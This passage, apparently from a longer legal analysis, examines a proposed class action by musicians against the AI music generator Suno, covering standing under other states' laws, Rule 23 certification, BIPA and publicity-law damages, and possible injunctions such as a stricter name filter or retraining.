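Calle and the other plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of other musicians as well as themselves. The case is a serious financial threat to Suno only if a judge allows this, because even large awards to 20 people would be small for a company valued at $5.4 billion.

### Suing under another state's law

To have standing, a plaintiff must have been injured personally. Suno objected in November that Illinois law gives a Tennessean like Isbell no rights, so he had no Illinois injury to sue over.

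The First Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Kelley, rejected a similar objection in *In re Asacol* (2018). Union health plans had sued the makers of a bowel disease drug for keeping cheaper versions off the market, and wanted to represent buyers in about half the states. The court let them invoke the laws of states where they had bought nothing, because winning under one state's law would largely decide the claim under another's.

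That reasoning would have helped the four original plaintiffs with some of their claims. Guy Forsyth has to prove in Texas that his name has commercial value, but a musician in New Jersey doesn't have to prove this, so a win for Forsyth would suggest a win in New Jersey. But none of the four had a biometric claim under their own state's law that could replace a BIPA claim, and none could sue on behalf of a dead musician.

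The 16 new plaintiffs fill most of these gaps. Their ten home states, together with the original four, cover every state in the case. The entries marked "probably" are based on where the musicians have made their careers.

| Law | Living plaintiff from there |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | Isbell |
| Georgia | Lowery |
| Texas | Forsyth |
| Florida | Calle |
| Illinois, including BIPA | Reilly |
| Michigan | Probably Carl Craig |
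| Pennsylvania | Probably Billy Price |
| Washington | Probably Elverum |
| Hawaii | Probably Reichel |
| Ohio | Possibly Loveless |
| California, New York, Massachusetts, New Jersey | At least one new plaintiff each |
| Puerto Rico | None |

The lack of a Puerto Rican plaintiff may not matter, because the original complaint in *Isbell v. Suno* (2026) defines the Puerto Rico subclass to include any musician whose name Suno accepts there, wherever the musician lives.

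Houghton's claim that the additions directly neutralise Suno's objections is about right for living musicians, but not for dead ones. The original complaint covers dead musicians under every law except California's and BIPA, but in 12 states the musician must have lived there. The widows of Willie Colón and Sam Moore can meet that condition in two states at most. The heirs of a blues singer who died in Chicago, for example, would have no plaintiff with a matching claim. *Asacol* might not help them either, because the plaintiffs themselves describe the laws on dead musicians as "materially different".

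Every class member also needs an injury to collect damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 recover for the false label because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 couldn't recover for it because the label had stayed in the bureau's files. Suno could argue that musicians whose names no customer has typed are like this second group.

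The plaintiffs would answer that Suno harmed those musicians when it built their identities into its model. This argument is more convincing for voiceprints than for names. Federal appeals courts have accepted that collecting biometric data without consent is a real injury, but it is harder to see what a musician loses when their name works as a prompt but nobody uses it.

### What the members of a class must share

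Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for a class action. The class must be too large for everyone to join individually, and its members must share an important question. The named plaintiffs must have typical claims and represent the others fairly. In a class action for damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, which is called predominance. A class action must also be better than separate suits in these cases.

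The proposed class will be large enough, and the plaintiffs have a good argument that the musicians' claims raise important common questions. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who accused Walmart of discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion. Here, by contrast, one company designed the software that responds to every musician's name.

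A class action may not suit everyone in the class. The plaintiffs say that individual recoveries may be too small to justify separate suits. That is plausible for Forsyth, but Taylor Swift could afford to sue alone and might want to. Other musicians may like Suno. Rule 23 would let both kinds of musician opt out of a damages class.

The plaintiffs prefer one class containing all their subclasses. If Kelley finds too many differences between the laws, they propose dividing the subclasses into two groups.

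| | Core subclasses | Issue subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Illinois (publicity and BIPA), California, Pennsylvania, Washington, New Jersey, Michigan, Hawaii, Puerto Rico | New York, Massachusetts, Georgia, Florida, Ohio, Texas, Tennessee; laws on dead musicians |
| Decided together | Liability and damages | Two common questions |
| Decided later | Little, according to the plaintiffs | Commercial value, direct promotion, who holds a dead musician's rights |

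The two questions common to the class are whether Suno extracted musicians' identifying attributes in training and used them to respond to names without consent, and whether copyright law preempts the claims. Preemption is well suited to a class-wide answer because it is mostly a question of law. The extraction question is riskier for the plaintiffs. If Suno's software uses a separate language model to turn names into descriptions, a jury could answer no even though the names work as prompts. Asking whether Suno uses names commercially would better fit the plaintiffs' strongest evidence.

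The plaintiffs also put BIPA in the core group with the publicity laws, but it doesn't belong there because it concerns the collection of data. They put all dead musicians in the issue group, yet several of their core definitions, including the one for Illinois, cover heirs too.

Even if the issue group won on both questions, Forsyth and every other Texan in the class would still have to prove the value of their own names. The plaintiffs suggest smaller groups or a special master, an official whom the judge appoints to handle such details. But if each musician's claim is worth little, few may bother with a second proceeding. Federal appeals courts also disagree about how freely judges can certify single issues when individual questions dominate the case.

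### Accepting a name and evoking a person

The hardest problem for the class is that it may include musicians to whom Suno did not do what the plaintiffs allege. A musician qualifies for most subclasses if v6 accepts their name, which anyone can check, but the resulting song may have nothing to do with the musician.

Elsewhere in the complaint, the plaintiffs describe a narrower class, musicians whose names activate "performer-specific capabilities" in Suno. They call this class "self-defining" because Suno's response to a name would show that the musician's identity is useful to Suno. The narrower class fits their legal theory better, but someone would have to establish which names produce such a response.

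*Asacol* is much less helpful to the musicians. About 10% of the drug buyers in that case suffered no harm because they would have kept buying the branded drug anyway. The First Circuit refused to certify the class because the companies were entitled to challenge each buyer's claim, which could mean thousands of challenges. In the musicians' case, the share of class members whose names produce only generic music could be far higher than 10%.

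The plaintiffs reply that Suno's design and records supply proof for everyone at once. They expect the records to show which musicians' attributes Suno "computed, tokenized, and stored". Such a list would largely solve the problem. But if Suno kept names out of its training data, as it says, there may be no list, and much of the claim about extraction would fail too. Kelley may therefore have to examine how the software works before deciding whether to certify the class, which judges can do when certification depends on such facts.

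Without a list, experts could automate the test. They could generate 20 songs from each name, compare the descriptions with those for invented names, and keep only musicians whose names reliably changed the descriptions. Using the same method for everyone helps with predominance, but it would show only that Suno had some information about a musician. Whether listeners would recognise a particular musician, such as Forsyth in a blues song, would still have to be decided individually.

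The plaintiffs could avoid most of this by arguing that Suno uses a name whenever its product responds to that name, whether or not the song evokes anyone. A judge could accept or reject that argument for the whole class. So the narrow claim about names is the easiest to certify, while claims about voices and personas would need much more individual evidence.

Contracts could still divide the class. The plaintiffs exclude anyone who personally signed a consent covering Suno's use. If a musician's label has licensed recordings to Suno, the plaintiffs still include all of the musician's claims from before the licence, and later claims over any identity rights the musician didn't sign away in writing. This limit is sensible, but Suno could argue that applying it means reading thousands of recording contracts.

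The BIPA subclass has a different flaw, which is that membership depends on whether Suno took a musician's voiceprint without the required consent. Nobody could know who belongs to it until the musicians had nearly proved their case. Courts often reject such "fail-safe" classes because, if the members lose, they turn out never to have been members and can sue again. The plaintiffs could fix this by redefining the subclass as all Illinois singers whose vocals were in Suno's training data.

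### What the laws allow musicians to recover

The plaintiffs ask for statutory damages, Suno's profits from the alleged conduct, punitive damages where the law permits them, lawyers' fees and an injunction. Mehta notes that they also want a declaration that Suno violated their rights. The complaint doesn't include any dollar amounts for these requests.

Statutory damages are sums that a law sets in advance, so musicians can recover them without proving how much money they lost.

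| Law | Set sum |
|---|---|
| BIPA | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one |
| Illinois publicity law | $1,000 |
| Washington | $1,500 |
| Ohio | $2,500 to $10,000 |
| Hawaii | $10,000 |
| New York, dead musicians | $2,000 |
| Texas, dead musicians | $2,500 |
| Puerto Rico | A range, higher for deliberate violations |
| All others in the case | None |

Most of these sums are minimums that apply if the musician's actual loss is smaller. In Ohio, plaintiffs instead choose between the set sum and their actual damages. California has a publicity statute with a minimum of $750, but the musicians sued under the state's judge-made law, which protects more of a person's identity and has no set sum.

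Where the law sets no fixed damages, musicians would have to prove their losses or claim a share of Suno's profits. If, for illustration, 2% of $300 million in annual revenue came from people typing musicians' names, that would be $6 million, or $6 each for a million musicians, before Suno deducted its costs. Isbell could probably show that a licence for his name is worth much more, but that evidence would apply only to him.

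Punitive damages depend on Suno's state of mind. Illinois allows them for wilful violations of its publicity law, and Massachusetts lets a judge triple the damages for knowing violations. The plaintiffs rely on the contrast between Suno's public promise to block names and what its product did. In their Georgia count, they call this bad faith and ask for lawyers' fees on that basis. Suno would cite its filter as evidence of good faith.

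### A class of 1,000 Illinois singers

BIPA has produced large awards. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had recklessly or intentionally violated the law 45,600 times by taking truck drivers' fingerprints. At $5,000 each, the judgment came to $228 million. The judge later threw out that sum because BIPA damages are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

Potential damages grew further in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates BIPA each time it scans someone. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. In August 2024 the state's legislators responded by limiting people to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. They set a similar limit for repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

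The table applies these rules to an invented class of 1,000 Illinois singers. The last row shows what the limit prevents, assuming Suno processed 100 recordings of each singer.

| Violation | Total | Share of Suno's $5.4 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent, one recovery each | $1 million | 0.02% |
| Reckless, one recovery each | $5 million | 0.09% |
| Reckless, one recovery for each recording | $500 million | 9.3% |

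At Suno's February rate of $300 million a year, $5 million is about six days' revenue. Adding $1,000 for each singer under the Illinois publicity law would bring the total to $6 million. The sum in the last row would exceed the $400 million that Suno raised in June.

Under the 2024 limit, Suno wouldn't owe further payments for collection if it trained another model on the same voiceprints, unless it had changed its method. The plaintiffs might argue that a new codec was a new method. They could also seek separate awards for breaches of BIPA's other duties, since the limit mentions only collection and disclosure.

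In late 2024, federal judges in Chicago disagreed about whether the limit covers conduct from before it took effect. Their disagreement matters less here because every model in the lawsuit came out after the limit took effect, though Suno may have collected some of the recordings before then.

BIPA damages would become a serious expense for Suno only if the class were much larger. If Suno had made voiceprints of a million American singers and 4% of them lived in Illinois, roughly the state's share of the population, damages at the reckless rate would total $200 million. Illinois singers may also belong to the proposed class in *Woulard v. Suno* (2025). A settlement in that case could end their BIPA claims in Boston, and they would be unlikely to be paid twice for the same voiceprint.

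The largest potential sum may come from the Puerto Rico subclass, which has no residence requirement. Even $1,000 each for a million musicians would be $1 billion. The plaintiffs promise that nobody will collect twice for the same use, but they would let each musician recover under whichever law allows the most. Suno would surely object to using Puerto Rican law for musicians with no connection to the island. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court stopped Kansas from applying its own law to a nationwide class when most of the claims had nothing to do with Kansas.

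### What a court could order Suno to do

An injunction could matter more to Suno than damages of a few million dollars. The plaintiffs want Kelley to forbid Suno from capturing, storing or commercially exploiting musicians' names, voices, "identifying attributes and simulations thereof" without consent. That wording is probably too broad, because federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. Suno's engineers couldn't tell from the word "attributes" whether a model may learn a common way of phrasing the blues.

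The plaintiffs would also have to show a continuing harm, for which they would need their tests on v6.

A stricter name filter would be the cheapest remedy. Suno could keep a list of protected names and catch versions with spaces or small spelling changes. But some names are also ordinary words. A filter that always blocked "Common" or "Chicks" would reject harmless prompts about common sense or baby chickens, so Suno might have to apply it only when the name stands alone or clearly refers to the musician. Kelley would also have to decide whether Suno could still replace a name with genre tags. The plaintiffs object to that too, but an order against it would come close to restricting style. A clear test would be whether users get anything from a protected name that they wouldn't get from an invented one.

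Retraining would be far more expensive and would make sense only if the plaintiffs prove that v6 itself contains their identities or voiceprints. If v6 learned no names, retraining it without names would change nothing, and a filter would be enough. Destroying a model has some precedent. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. But that was a settlement, and Everalbum had misled its own users.

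Suno could also have to keep records of who consented, whether the consent covers a name, a voice or both, and when it ends. It will need similar records for the Warner artists who opt in.

The musicians might get an injunction more easily than damages. Rule 23 has a separate category for injunctions against conduct that affects a whole class in the same way, and it doesn't require common questions to predominate over individual ones. The plaintiffs didn't ask for that kind of class in August, but it would suit a dispute over a filter. It would also be simpler for Suno to block a musician's name everywhere than to block it in Illinois and allow it in Georgia.
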